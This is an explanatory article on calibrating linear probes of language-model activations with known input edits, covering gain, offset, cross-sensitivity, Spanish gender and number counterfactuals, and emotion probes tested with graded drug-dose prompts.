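# Calibrating linear probes of neural network activations with known input changes

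## What it means to calibrate a linear probe with a known input change

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a neural network's activations, with the weights chosen so that the sum tracks a quantity such as the birth year of a person named in the text, or whether a statement is true. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds at a given stage of processing, and some hope to use them to flag errors while a model runs. Calibrating a probe with a known input change means editing the input so that the quantity changes by a known amount, measuring how much the probe's output changes, and using the ratio of the two changes to convert later changes in output into units of the quantity. This is like putting a one-kilogram weight on an unmarked spring scale and marking where the pointer stops.

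### Activations and scores

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. That vector is the activation, h. In Llama-2-7B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, it has 4,096 entries. The probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

The result s is the score, and the target is the quantity the researcher wants it to track. To fit the probe, the researcher collects inputs with known target values (the labels), runs the network on each, and finds the w and b that bring the scores closest to the labels. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) gives the usual method for a numerical target, which is to minimise the sum of squared differences between score and label, either without a penalty on large weights or with one, which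 makes it ridge regression. For a yes-or-no target, most people use logistic regression, which passes the score through an S-shaped curve to get a probability.

A linear probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can compute the target from other information in the activation. The flexible probe's success is then evidence more about the probe than about the network.

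### Why a good fit leaves the sensitivity open

Even if a probe predicts the labels well on inputs it wasn't fitted to, its score may not rise by one unit when the target does. In ordinary data, the target rarely rises without other properties of the input changing too, so accurate predictions don't show how the score responds to the target alone.

In a hypothetical collection of medical reports, each extra unit of severity comes with one extra unit of length. The network represents severity along one direction of the activation and length along another, so a linear probe's score is a multiple of severity plus a multiple of length. Fitting the probe to predict severity only requires the two multiples to sum to 1. A probe with multiples of 1 and 0 fits perfectly, as does one with 0.3 and 0.7, and even one with 0 and 1, which ignores severity altogether. More reports from the same collection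 can't show which of the three probes we have. We can find out by editing a report to raise its severity by one unit without changing its length, because the three scores then change by 1, 0.3 and 0 respectively.

The same problem occurs in real data, though they are messier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe for one may respond to the other. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that spurious correlations are a considerable risk simply because activations have so many dimensions. One remedy they list is counterfactual data, in which someone changes the concept itself, for example by replacing the dog in a picture with a cat.

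It helps to write the leak out. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses an activation as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each with its own strength fᵢ. The part of the score that comes from the activation is then approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Every active feature whose direction is not orthogonal to w contributes to the probe's output, even if it is unrelated to the target.

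R², the usual measure of fit, doesn't settle the matter either. It is the share of the variation in the target that the scores account for, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that it has no fixed meaning from one dataset to the next. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of simulated studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. When the data shifted towards noisier studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best R² achievable from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's score, rescaled so that 0 is the R² that simple inputs already reach and 1 is the best achievable, went from 0.78 to 0.82. The representation therefore stayed about as informative as before, despite the fall in R².

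Scores also can't be taken at face value because least-squares fitting shrinks them towards the mean, even when no correlated feature distorts them. Across the data used to fit an ordinary least-squares probe, the score rises by an average of R² for each unit increase in the label. If R² is 0.6, inputs whose labels differ by ten units differ in score by about six on average. A ridge penalty shrinks the scores further.

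Paired inputs put more pressure on a probe than single ones. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model chooses one branch of a small graph and abandons the other. On the abandoned branch one state continues towards a reward and another leads to a dead end; in the paired world the two swap roles, while the labels and the chosen action stay the same. A probe that relies on some constant feature gives the same answer in both worlds and must get one of them wrong. For one target, probe accuracy was at most 0.82 on single worlds and about 0.69 on pairs. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, though, much of that fall is just arithmetic (0.82 squared is 0.67), so I wouldn't

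 read much into the gap.

### Gain and offset

What pins the sensitivity down is an edit. Take a set of inputs, change each so that the target moves by a known amount, run the network on both versions and subtract the scores. Each original with its edited version is a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ as nearly as possible in one feature only. The gain is the average over pairs:

gain = mean change in score ÷ known change in target

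If the edits raise the target by 2 units and the probe's score rises by 0.6 on average, the gain is 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.3 per unit. If the score later rises by 0.9 between two inputs, the estimated change in the target is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 units, rather than the 0.9 units given by reading the raw score directly.

The gain converts a change in score into a change in the target. Converting a single score into a target value also requires an offset, which is the score the probe would give if the target were zero and everything else about the input stayed the same. For example, with a gain of 0.3, an input with a known target value of 5 and a score of 1.9 has an offset of 1.9 − 5 × 0.3 = 0.4. A score of 2.8 on a comparable input then corresponds to (2.8 − 0.4) ÷ 0.3 = 8 units. The offset includes the fitted constant b and whatever the topic, length and style of the text add to the score, so it varies from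 input to input. Pairs are useful because these contributions cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, as long as they are additive.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes two directions that people often confuse. One is perpendicular to the surface that best separates positive from negative examples. The other is the direction in which an activation must move for the model to treat the feature as having the opposite value. These directions can differ. If a one-unit change in the target moves the activation by a vector t, the gain is the resulting change in the probe's score, w·t, where w is the probe's weight vector. The gain depends on both the probe and the network, so two equally accurate probes can have different gains, and the same probe can have different gains where t differs.

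The idea is standard in the science of measurement. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's vocabulary, defines sensitivity as the change in an instrument's indication divided by the corresponding change in the quantity being measured. It notes that sensitivity can depend on the value of the quantity, and that the change has to be large compared with the instrument's resolution. It defines calibration as first relating indications to known values under specified conditions, then using that relation to turn an indication into a result. For a probe, this means measuring the gain and then dividing by it.

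IUPAC's *sensitivity of a measuring system*, the chemists' version of the definition, notes that sensitivity can come from the slope of a calibration curve, which is a reason to try edits of several sizes. It also warns against confusing sensitivity with the limit of detection, which is easy to do with probes too. Suppose 25 pairs, each edited to change the target by 2 units, give a mean change in score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the mean is 0.1, so the gain is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05, which is fairly precise. But a single later comparison still has a standard deviation of 0.5, or about 1.7 units of the target. The noise floor, the smallest change in score that one can tell apart from unrelated variation, can therefore be high even when the gain is well measured.

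### Two probes and two features

A probe for one feature usually responds a little to others. This response is its cross-sensitivity, and with several probes one can measure it and correct for it. Take feature A and feature B, with a probe for each. Edit A alone, then B alone, and record how far both scores move per unit:

| | One unit of A | One unit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of probe A | 0.3 | 0.1 |
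| Score of probe B | 0.05 | 0.4 |

This is the response matrix, R = [[0.3, 0.1], [0.05, 0.4]]. The gains lie on the diagonal and the cross-sensitivities off it.

Now let A rise by 2 and B by 1. Probe A moves by 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7, and probe B by 0.05 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.5. Dividing each score change by its own gain gives 2.33 and 1.25, which overstates A by 17% and B by 25%. Solving the two equations together, which amounts to inverting R, recovers the truth. The determinant is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.115, and

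- change in A = (0.4 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.5) ÷ 0.115 = 2
- change in B = (0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.7) ÷ 0.115 = 1

Biologists do this routinely in flow cytometry, which identifies cells by the fluorescent dyes attached to them. Each detector is meant to measure one dye but also picks up light from the others. To correct for this, laboratories run control samples that each contain a single dye, use the results to fill in a matrix of spillover coefficients, and invert the matrix, as the review *Spectral Flow Cytometry* describes. The review also notes that the correction gets harder as the number of dyes grows.

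A similar difficulty arises when two probes respond to nearly the same things. With the matrix above, an error of 0.01 in probe A's score shifts the estimate of A by 0.035. If both gains were 0.3 and both cross-sensitivities 0.28, the same error would shift it by 0.26. The matrix also covers only the edited features, and it assumes that their effects add up, so it fails where one feature changes the effect of another.

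### The other meaning of "calibration"

Most papers that talk about calibrating a probe mean something else: adjusting its scores so that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among statements that get a probability of 80%, about 80% should turn out to be true. The common tool is Platt scaling, which *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) writes as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(A·s + B))

with A and B fitted on labelled examples set aside for the purpose. Isotonic regression drops the S-shape and fits any curve that never reverses direction.

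In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) show why people calibrate probes. They trained probes on four open models to detect wrong medical answers. The probes ranked right answers above wrong ones better than simple measures of the models' own uncertainty did, but their raw scores were severely miscalibrated, so a score of 0.8 could not be read as an 80% chance that the answer was right.

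Platt scaling multiplies the score by one constant and adds another, as a correction for gain and offset would, but it gets the constants from label frequencies, not from changing the target. For example, a truth probe that responds only to confident wording can have perfectly calibrated probabilities on a dataset where the true statements happen to be the confident ones, but its score won't change if a true statement is made false and the wording stays equally confident. Conversely, a carefully measured gain doesn't determine how often a score above some threshold is right.

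### Changing the input and changing the activations

An input intervention edits the text and lets the network compute a new activation, whereas an activation intervention changes the activation directly while the network runs. Much of the causal work on probes uses activation interventions. Emneby and colleagues replace one component of an activation with its value from a prompt about someone else, and check whether the model's output changes to match. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) adds a concept direction in varying amounts and measures the slope of the output against the amount added, a ratio much like a gain.

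When a researcher adds a vector Δh to the activation that a linear probe takes in, the score changes by w·Δh, where w is the probe's weight vector. This change follows from the definition of the probe, so the intervention tests what the rest of the network does with the direction of Δh and cannot measure how the probe responds to the target. These can differ, because a score may follow the target closely along a direction that later layers ignore.

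Deleting a probe's direction from the activations and checking whether performance drops can fail to show that a network needs the information, because the deletion may disturb only one linear format of it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that a newly fitted probe can still recover the quantity after such a deletion. Deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while random deletions of matching size reduced it by less than 0.03.

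### What the corrected reading takes for granted

Few papers calibrate linear probes all the way from known edits to a corrected reading. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, treats a reading of activations as a measurement with a unit and a noise level, but reads single neurons. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, fits a gain from a few known changes and tests it on others left out of the fit, but changes activations rather than inputs and reads model outputs. *PRISM* (2026) is perhaps the closest. It edits texts in known ways, for instance in length or formality, and uses the resulting shifts to calibrate language models that grade text, though it uses "probe" to mean the edit. Several of the most useful cases come from researchers who were studying something else, such as whether a model uses a direction or whether a monitor still works on new data.

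Those cases matter here because they test three assumptions behind the division by 0.3.

One condition is that the edit changes the target and nothing else the probe responds to. This is hard to arrange in text, because swapping one word for another changes the word's frequency and perhaps the number of tokens as well as the meaning. A useful check is to hold the target fixed and change other things, so that any change in the score is cross-sensitivity. Mishra and colleagues built material of this sort by having a language model rewrite 500 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles from textbook prose to internet slang. They report ranking quality rather than shifts in score. The chance that a correct answer outranks a wrong one fell by about 0.10 on average outside the textbook style.

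Another assumption is that the gain is constant over the range in use. For 24 questions, *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) measured how the activation at the last token of the prompt responded to very small changes at the word that varied, and extrapolated to a full swap of that word. The predicted change was 4.5 to 15 times too small and pointed in an essentially unrelated direction. Since a probe's score is a linear function of the activation, there is little reason to trust a gain measured with very small changes when the real edit replaces a whole word. The obvious precaution is to measure the gain with changes of the size one expects to read, and to test it on held-out interventions of other sizes.

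The last assumption, and probably the most fragile, is that the gain is the same in other contexts. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a feature the network reads out through a linear map must stay in the same subspace across contexts (in the simplest case, a single direction), though its magnitude still depends on the context. If they're right, a probe can have the right direction in every context but a different gain in each. *PRISM* found something like this in its graders, whose responses to edits correlated at 0.68 when the same texts were repeated in the same order, but at only 0.32 when the order changed.

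Analytical chemists face an equivalent problem when other substances in a sample alter the instrument's response. They work around it by adding a known amount of the substance they are measuring to the sample itself, instead of relying on a calibration curve from clean solutions. For a probe, that would mean making the known edit to the input whose reading is in doubt, which would require at least one extra run of the network per reading.

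## Paired sentences: editing grammatical number and gender

Grammar is a convenient source of counterfactual pairs, because fixed rules determine how a sentence has to change when a noun changes from singular to plural or from masculine to feminine. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) used those rules to edit ordinary Spanish sentences and measured how the edits moved the activations of three language models (multilingual BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and a small Spanish GPT-2). The models are old and tiny by current standards, but the reasoning about what a paired edit estimates doesn't depend on their age or size.

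### Editing a Spanish sentence

*El programador talentoso escribió el código* means "the talented programmer wrote the code", where the programmer is a man. To make the programmer a woman, the article and adjective must change along with the noun, giving *la programadora talentosa*. The second *el* must stay because it belongs to *código*.

Amini and colleagues tell the two articles apart with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. Their algorithm works down the tree. At each noun, it copies the sentence, changes the noun, and re-inflects the articles and adjectives that depend on it, along with the verb if the noun is its subject. They call the results naturalistic counterfactuals because each starts from a sentence someone actually wrote.

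The algorithm edits gender only for nouns that refer to living beings. *Puente* (bridge) is always masculine, so it has no feminine version to compare. The algorithm keeps the meaning of the rest of the sentence, even when the result is odd. For example, it changes "the woman gave birth to 6 babies" to "the man gave birth to 6 babies". Such sentences are useful because they break the usual link between a noun's gender and what people write about it.

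The sentences came from two annotated collections, AnCora and GSD. The main AnCora portion supplied 1,029 masculine and 203 feminine nouns for the gender edits, and 14,602 singular and 6,692 plural nouns for the number edits. GSD supplied 403 masculine and 135 feminine nouns, and 9,141 singular and 3,993 plural nouns. A native speaker checked 100 of the edited sentences and found 73 correct.

### The paired average and the plain difference

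Let h be the activation at the edited noun. The average treatment effect of gender, a term from the statistics of experiments, is the average change in h when the gender changes and the rest of the sentence stays the same. Amini and colleagues estimate it by

ψ(paired) = average over all sentences of [h(masculine version) − h(feminine version)]

where one version is the original and the other is the edit. They compare this with the estimate available to someone who has no edits:

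ψ(plain) = average h over masculine sentences − average h over feminine sentences

For a linear probe with weights w, the gain for a switch from feminine to masculine is w·ψ(paired). These edits switch between only two values, so they can't show whether the gain stays constant over a range. Testing this requires graded changes, such as the drug doses in the next section.

The plain difference in average scores can include the effect of topic as well as gender. Suppose a probe's score starts at 0 and rises by 0.4 when the noun is masculine and by 0.5 when the sentence is about sport. Suppose also that 80% of the masculine sentences are about sport but only 30% of the feminine ones are. The masculine sentences then score 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.80 on average and the feminine ones 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the plain difference is 0.65. Editing a sentence's gender doesn't change its topic. A sentence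 about sport scores 0.9 in its masculine version and 0.5 in its feminine version, and any other sentence scores 0.4 and 0, so the paired difference is always 0.4. The extra 0.25 in the plain difference comes entirely from the unequal share of sport sentences, and collecting more sentences won't remove it.

However, each pair compares an original sentence with an edited one, so any unintended change, such as a wrongly inflected adjective, ends up in the difference. An artefact of constant size would cancel if half the originals were masculine and half feminine, because it would count equally often for each gender, but about 84% of the originals in AnCora were masculine. Amini and colleagues repeated the analysis on a balanced version and got similar results, so the artefact was probably small.

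### What the Spanish edits showed

The paired averages from AnCora and GSD pointed in nearly the same direction, while the plain differences agreed with them less well. At the noun in BERT, the cosine similarity between the paired average and the plain difference was 0.80 for gender but 0.96 for number (1 means the same direction). For number, the plain difference therefore gave almost the same direction without any edited sentences.

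A second test gave similar results. Amini and colleagues hid a word, added the average effect to the activation at that position, and compared RoBERTa's predictions with those it made for the properly edited sentence. When the hidden word was the noun, adding the paired average closed 59% of the gap for gender and 56% for number, while adding the plain difference closed 54% and 59%. Individual sentences varied so much that neither difference between the methods means much, but an average shift evidently captures a good part of an edit's effect.

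The paired average captures only part of the difference between the two versions of a sentence. When Amini and colleagues looked for the directions along which the versions differ, the main direction was almost identical to the paired average, with a cosine of about 0.99, but in BERT and RoBERTa it accounted for only about 20% of the variation. A probe with weight on the other directions will respond differently to the same edit in different sentences. The average effect also depends on the kind of word where it is measured. For gender, the effect at the noun had a cosine of 0.86 with the effect at adjectives, but only 0.58 with the effect at articles and other determiners. A gain measured at one kind of word therefore shouldn't be carried over to another.

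Probes trained in the usual way on unedited sentences predicted gender almost perfectly at the noun. At a token meant to summarise the whole sentence (the last token, in GPT-2), their accuracy was still above 90%, but it fell to around 60% when edited versions were added to the test set. A probe that relied only on the surrounding meaning would get 50% on such pairs. Most of the original accuracy at that position must therefore have come from context that correlates with gender, and the edit often changed the probe's output too little to change its answer. Training on edited sentences helped considerably but didn't close the gap.

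### Natural sentences or templates

A simpler way to make pairs is to fill a slot in a fixed sentence, called a template, with one word and then the other. This guarantees that the edit is correct, which Amini and colleagues can't guarantee for their edits. They prefer natural sentences because templates cover too narrow a range of structures for an average over them to represent the language.

To test this, they translated two English template sets about people in various occupations, Winogender and WinoBias, into 2,740 Spanish pairs. The average effect from these pairs had a low cosine similarity with the one from natural sentences. The translation may explain some of the difference, since they had to put "handsome" or "pretty" before the nouns to make Google Translate choose the right gender. More importantly, the low similarity doesn't show that the template average is wrong. A probe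 is best calibrated on the kind of sentences it will be used on, so natural sentences are better for a probe meant for general text, provided the edits are good enough.

### Direction and size in Park, Choe and Veitch

An average over pairs is most useful if the pairs agree. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, make that agreement the definition of a linear representation. They treat a concept as something one can change in isolation, and specify it by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as king and queen. The last layer of a language model turns the text so far into a vector λ, and the model has another vector γ(y) for every word y it could output. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Gender has a linear representation if the difference for every pair is a positive multiple of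 a single vector g:

γ(queen) − γ(king) = α g, with α > 0

The log odds of "queen" against "king" are λ·γ(queen) − λ·γ(king), which equals α(λ·g). So g itself works as a linear probe for gender, and unlike a fitted probe, it doesn't pick up features that correlate with gender. For example, if French text were mostly about men, a fitted probe could learn to treat French as evidence that a text is about men.

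The direction g is the same for every pair, but α varies and may be larger for king and queen than for the French *roi* and *reine*. Park and colleagues also define the concept for input texts, using pairs like "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". That definition also fixes the direction but not its size. So even in this idealised theory, a gain measured on one set of pairs may be wrong for another. The section on truth and negation covers how far pair differences can vary with context.

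Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B, including verb endings, capital cities and translation between languages. For each pair of words that differ in a concept, they compared the difference between the word vectors with the average difference for the concept's other pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, these aligned much better than they did for random pairs of words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The results support a shared direction for each concept in output words, but a calibration needs the directions for input texts. Park and colleagues say that prompts that differ only in the target concept are hard to find, so they derived those directions from the word vectors instead of measuring them with edited prompts.

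Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) narrow these claims in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They point out that the theory applies only to the last layer, but many probes read middle layers. Some features also lack a natural opposite. For example, a network can have a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, but it's unclear what the other half of the pair would be.

Park and colleagues had also reported that concepts which can vary independently lie at right angles under a suitable measure of angle. This is only weak evidence of low cross-sensitivity, meaning that editing one concept does not affect the probe for another, because random concepts in so many dimensions are also nearly at right angles, as Lee and colleagues note. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong forum post, reports the pattern practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't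 occur.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, stress that a pair difference v and a probe's weights w are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix A, which puts them in new coordinates, turns v into Av, and w must then be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A to keep the scores the same. This can change the length of v and the cosines quoted above, but it doesn't change the gain, w·v, so it is safer to compare the sizes of differences by gain than by length.

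### Total and direct effects

The main objection to this method is that nobody can edit gender alone. Almost any word swap changes word frequency and token count. Here the article and the adjective change too, and the model may represent other traits of a female programmer differently from those of a male one. The measured difference includes the effects of all these changes, so it is a total effect. The direct effect of gender is the difference that would remain if the other factors were held fixed.

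Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, illustrate the distinction with umbrellas. Rain leads people to carry umbrellas partly because the forecast predicted it, and fixing the forecast at "sun" regardless of the weather would show how much of the effect comes through the forecast. Blocking one route is harder in a sentence. Changing the noun's gender but keeping the old article gives the ungrammatical *el programadora*, and the activations may then respond to the error. Intervening on the model instead of the text doesn't clearly give a cleaner change either. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reports that even interventions designed to be minimal considerably altered the text that models then generated.

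The total effect is the right gain if later changes in the target bring the same changes in wording. But a gain measured on *programador* and *programadora* could easily be too high for *estudiante* (student), which looks the same for both genders, so only the words around it show which is meant.

### Matched pairs, varied edits and placebos

One remedy is to choose pairs that match on other properties that might interfere. Park and colleagues used only words that Llama-2 encodes as a single token, which removes differences in token count. Word frequency is harder to handle if the feminine form is usually rarer, because the bias then has the same sign in most pairs and averaging won't remove it. Including words like *enfermera* (female nurse), whose feminine form is more common, would help.

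Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, use statistical matching for features that are difficult to edit. To estimate how an attribute of a text affects its readers, they reweight unedited texts so that the rest of the language has a similar distribution with and without the attribute. The estimate is biased to the extent that their description of the rest of the language omits something relevant. A more detailed description omits less, but makes it harder to find comparable texts with and without the attribute.

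It also helps to change the same feature in several ways. A single pair of words can correspond to several concepts at once (*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, 2025), so one pair isn't enough to tell which concept changed the score. If changing gender through a noun ending, a pronoun and a first name gives a similar gain each time, spelling and token count are unlikely to explain it. If the gains differ, a single correction factor won't work for all three kinds of edit.

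Language models can now rewrite texts that no grammatical rule covers, but they change more than they should. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change only the target attribute. They therefore rewrite each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compare the two rewrites instead of using the original. They tested this on a reward model, a network that grades text, by adding typos to film reviews that start with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewritten to start with a consonant, it scored −5.6, which would suggest that the initial vowel lowered the score by 2 points. Rewritten again to start with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct estimate of zero for the vowel's effect, because the 2-point difference was due to the typos.

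The method would apply to a probe's score in the same way. It requires that the unwanted changes be similar in both directions and that their effects add to the target's effect without interacting with it. Simpler checks can catch the more obvious failures. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a second model to judge each rewrite and automatically checks that the gender markers agree and that the word count is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original, which still allows a fair amount of change in length.

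A placebo edit changes the wording but not the target, for example by replacing *programador* with another masculine word for the same job. If placebo edits shift the probe's score on average, editing itself has an effect, which one can subtract if the effects are additive. The spread of the placebo shifts gives an estimate of the noise floor.

The placebo edit should change about as much text as the real edit. *Compared to What?* (2026), which studies model outputs rather than probes, recommends paraphrases that change the same percentage of tokens, because outputs change more when more of the text changes. Against that baseline, only 5 of 120 tests on MedPerturb, a set of altered clinical texts, remained significant. If the tests used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six significant results. A gender effect on a collection of short biographies did remain significant.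 The baseline may be somewhat too strict, though, because a paraphrase that slightly alters the meaning inflates the placebo effect.

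## Drug doses in a prompt: emotion probes in Claude and Llama

A number in a prompt, unlike a noun's gender, can take many values while the words around it stay the same. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) uses such numbers to test emotion probes in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic. In its main example, a user mentions having taken Tylenol (paracetamol), and the dose ranges from safe to life-threatening.

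The probes are meant to detect emotion concepts, such as fear or calm, that are relevant to the text the model is processing. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything.

### From stories to emotion vectors

They began with 171 emotion words and had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for "afraid" is

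v(afraid) = average activation over the "afraid" stories − average activation over all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. Every emotion gets the same 100 topics, so most of the effect of topic should cancel too, although the stories, unlike the Spanish sentences, aren't edits of one another.

Some of the vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model, found the main directions that together accounted for half the variation in its activations, and removed these directions from every vector. They report that this reduced some token-to-token noise and that the main findings hold without this step. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

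At no point does this procedure fit a vector to a numerical label. A probe for birth year at least starts out in years, even if its gain is wrong, but an emotion vector starts out with no unit at all. The usual reading is the cosine similarity between the vector and the activation h:

score = v·h ÷ (|v| |h|)

The cosine isn't quite a linear probe, because it also divides by the length of the activation h. If a higher dose raised v·h by 10% and also made h 10% longer, the cosine wouldn't change. Measuring a gain in the sense used so far therefore requires recording v·h as well.

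### The numerical prompts

The Tylenol template is "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". Hong (2026) repeated the experiment on an open model and, in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, counts six such templates in the original, each with curves for "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm". Another of the six varies how many hours someone has gone without food or drink.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that as the Tylenol dose becomes life-threatening, "afraid" activates more strongly and "calm" declines. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the dose range as 500 to 16,000 mg. The changes are small in absolute terms, since by Hong's reading all the cosines in the original chart lie between about −0.08 and 0.08.

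Sofroniew and colleagues read the activation at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. On eight other prompts, probe values at that colon correlated at 0.87 with values in the reply, compared with 0.59 for values at the punctuation mark ending the user's message. So the "afraid" score at the colon probably reflects the coming reply more than the user's mood.

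In a second Tylenol prompt, the user feels great, has no pain left and wants help getting more of the drug, and only the dose changes, from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg. The "terrified" probe scored higher at 8,000 mg even though the user is equally cheerful in both versions. At the digit that differs, early layers showed no clear difference between the doses. The difference grew in later layers and peaked sharply at the colon. The gain for the same edit could therefore be near zero or substantial, depending on the layer and the token, so a gain for an emotion probe means little unless both are stated.

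### Direction, monotonicity and saturation

A plot of score against dose is called a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology. Most basically, it shows whether the score moves in the right direction. A fear probe whose score fell as the overdose grew would be a poor one. The curve also shows whether the response is monotonic, meaning that it never reverses. If the score rises up to 4,000 mg and then falls, two different doses can give the same score, so the score alone doesn't identify the dose. The curve may also saturate, meaning that it flattens and further increases in dose no longer change the score.

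Some invented scores show how these affect the gain:

| Dose (mg) | "Afraid" score | Gain since the previous dose, per 1,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.000 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 4,000 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| 8,000 | 0.050 | 0.006 |
| 16,000 | 0.050 | 0 |

Dividing the total rise by the full dose range gives an average of 0.0032 per 1,000 mg, which doesn't match the gain at any step. If the reading is 0.050, we can infer only that the dose was about 8,000 mg or more.

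The flat stretch at the top has at least two possible causes. The model may be unable to represent more fear, or a higher dose may not call for more, since 8,000 mg is already life-threatening. (A linear probe can't saturate by itself, so the flattening has to happen in the network or in the division by |h|.) One test would be to keep the dose at 16,000 mg and add another alarming detail, such as the user being alone and losing consciousness. If the score rose, that would show it had not reached its maximum, but if it didn't, either explanation could still be right.

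Another possible explanation for the curve is that the probe responds to the numbers themselves, which are larger and often have more digits at higher doses. The second Tylenol prompt controls for the number of digits, because it replaces a 1 with an 8, but 8,000 is still the larger number. A good control would keep the numeral but make the dose harmless, for example by changing milligrams to micrograms, so that 8,000 means a dose of 8 mg. Templates in which a larger number is good news would also help.

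### Milligrams are not units of fear

Knowing the exact dose is not enough to calibrate the probe, because the probe's target is fear, and no one has a reference value for how much fear goes with 8,000 mg of Tylenol. In the table, the score rises by 0.024 between 4,000 and 8,000 mg. If fear rises by 2 units on some scale over that range, the gain is 0.012 per unit, but if the scale's units are a tenth the size, the gain is 0.0012. The choice of scale is arbitrary, and testing more doses would not settle it.

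The shape of the curve is also ambiguous, because danger isn't proportional to dose. Going from 500 to 1,000 mg hardly changes the danger, while going from 1,000 to 8,000 mg could kill someone. A bend in the curve might therefore mean that the probe's gain changes, or that its gain is constant and the danger rises unevenly with dose. Graded doses test whether the gain per milligram is constant, which there was little reason to expect, but they leave open whether the gain per unit of fear is constant.

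Elsewhere in their paper, Sofroniew and colleagues express some activations in standard deviations, using the mean and spread over more than 6,000 transcripts. This makes readings easier to compare, but the unit depends on which transcripts were used. One could instead define a unit from the stories, so that 0 is the average over all the emotions and 1 is the average "afraid" story. This unit would be arbitrary, as degrees Celsius are, and that is fine. But because it comes from averages over many tokens of fiction, it may not hold at a single colon in a chat.

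A weaker test compares two templates without needing a unit. Suppose people judge a particular overdose to be as frightening as a particular number of hours without water, and a safe dose to be as frightening as a short wait. The "afraid" score should then change by the same amount between the safe and frightening versions of each template. If it doesn't, either the gain depends on the context or people's judgements don't match what the model represents.

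### The same prompts in Llama

Hong's reproduction uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It follows the original method where that method is explicit, using 205,200 stories and vectors from layer 21 of 32. For the numerical prompts, it measures activations at the last token. The Tylenol doses range from 500 to 8,000 mg.

Hong computed the Spearman correlation for each of the 24 combinations of template and emotion. This correlation is 1 if the score rises at every step, however unevenly, and −1 if it falls at every step. It had the expected sign in 19 of the 24 combinations, and its absolute value was above 0.7 in 20. The "afraid" score rose with the Tylenol dose and with the hours without food, as it had in Claude.

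Five of the 24 combinations lacked the expected sign, but only four had a weak correlation, so at least one responded strongly in the wrong direction. That is worse for a probe than a weak response, because recalibrating won't help unless one knows in advance to flip the sign. The 19 combinations with the expected sign are also less evidence than they sound, because the four curves in a template come from the same prompts, and "afraid" and "calm" are close to opposites. The number of independent tests is closer to six than 24.

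It's unclear whether the size of the response transferred. Hong labels the scores as cosine similarities, but they range from −1.5 to 2.0, and a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. They are probably projections that weren't divided by the length of the activation. Hong attributes the wider range to differences in activation length between the models, which could explain it for projections but not for cosines.

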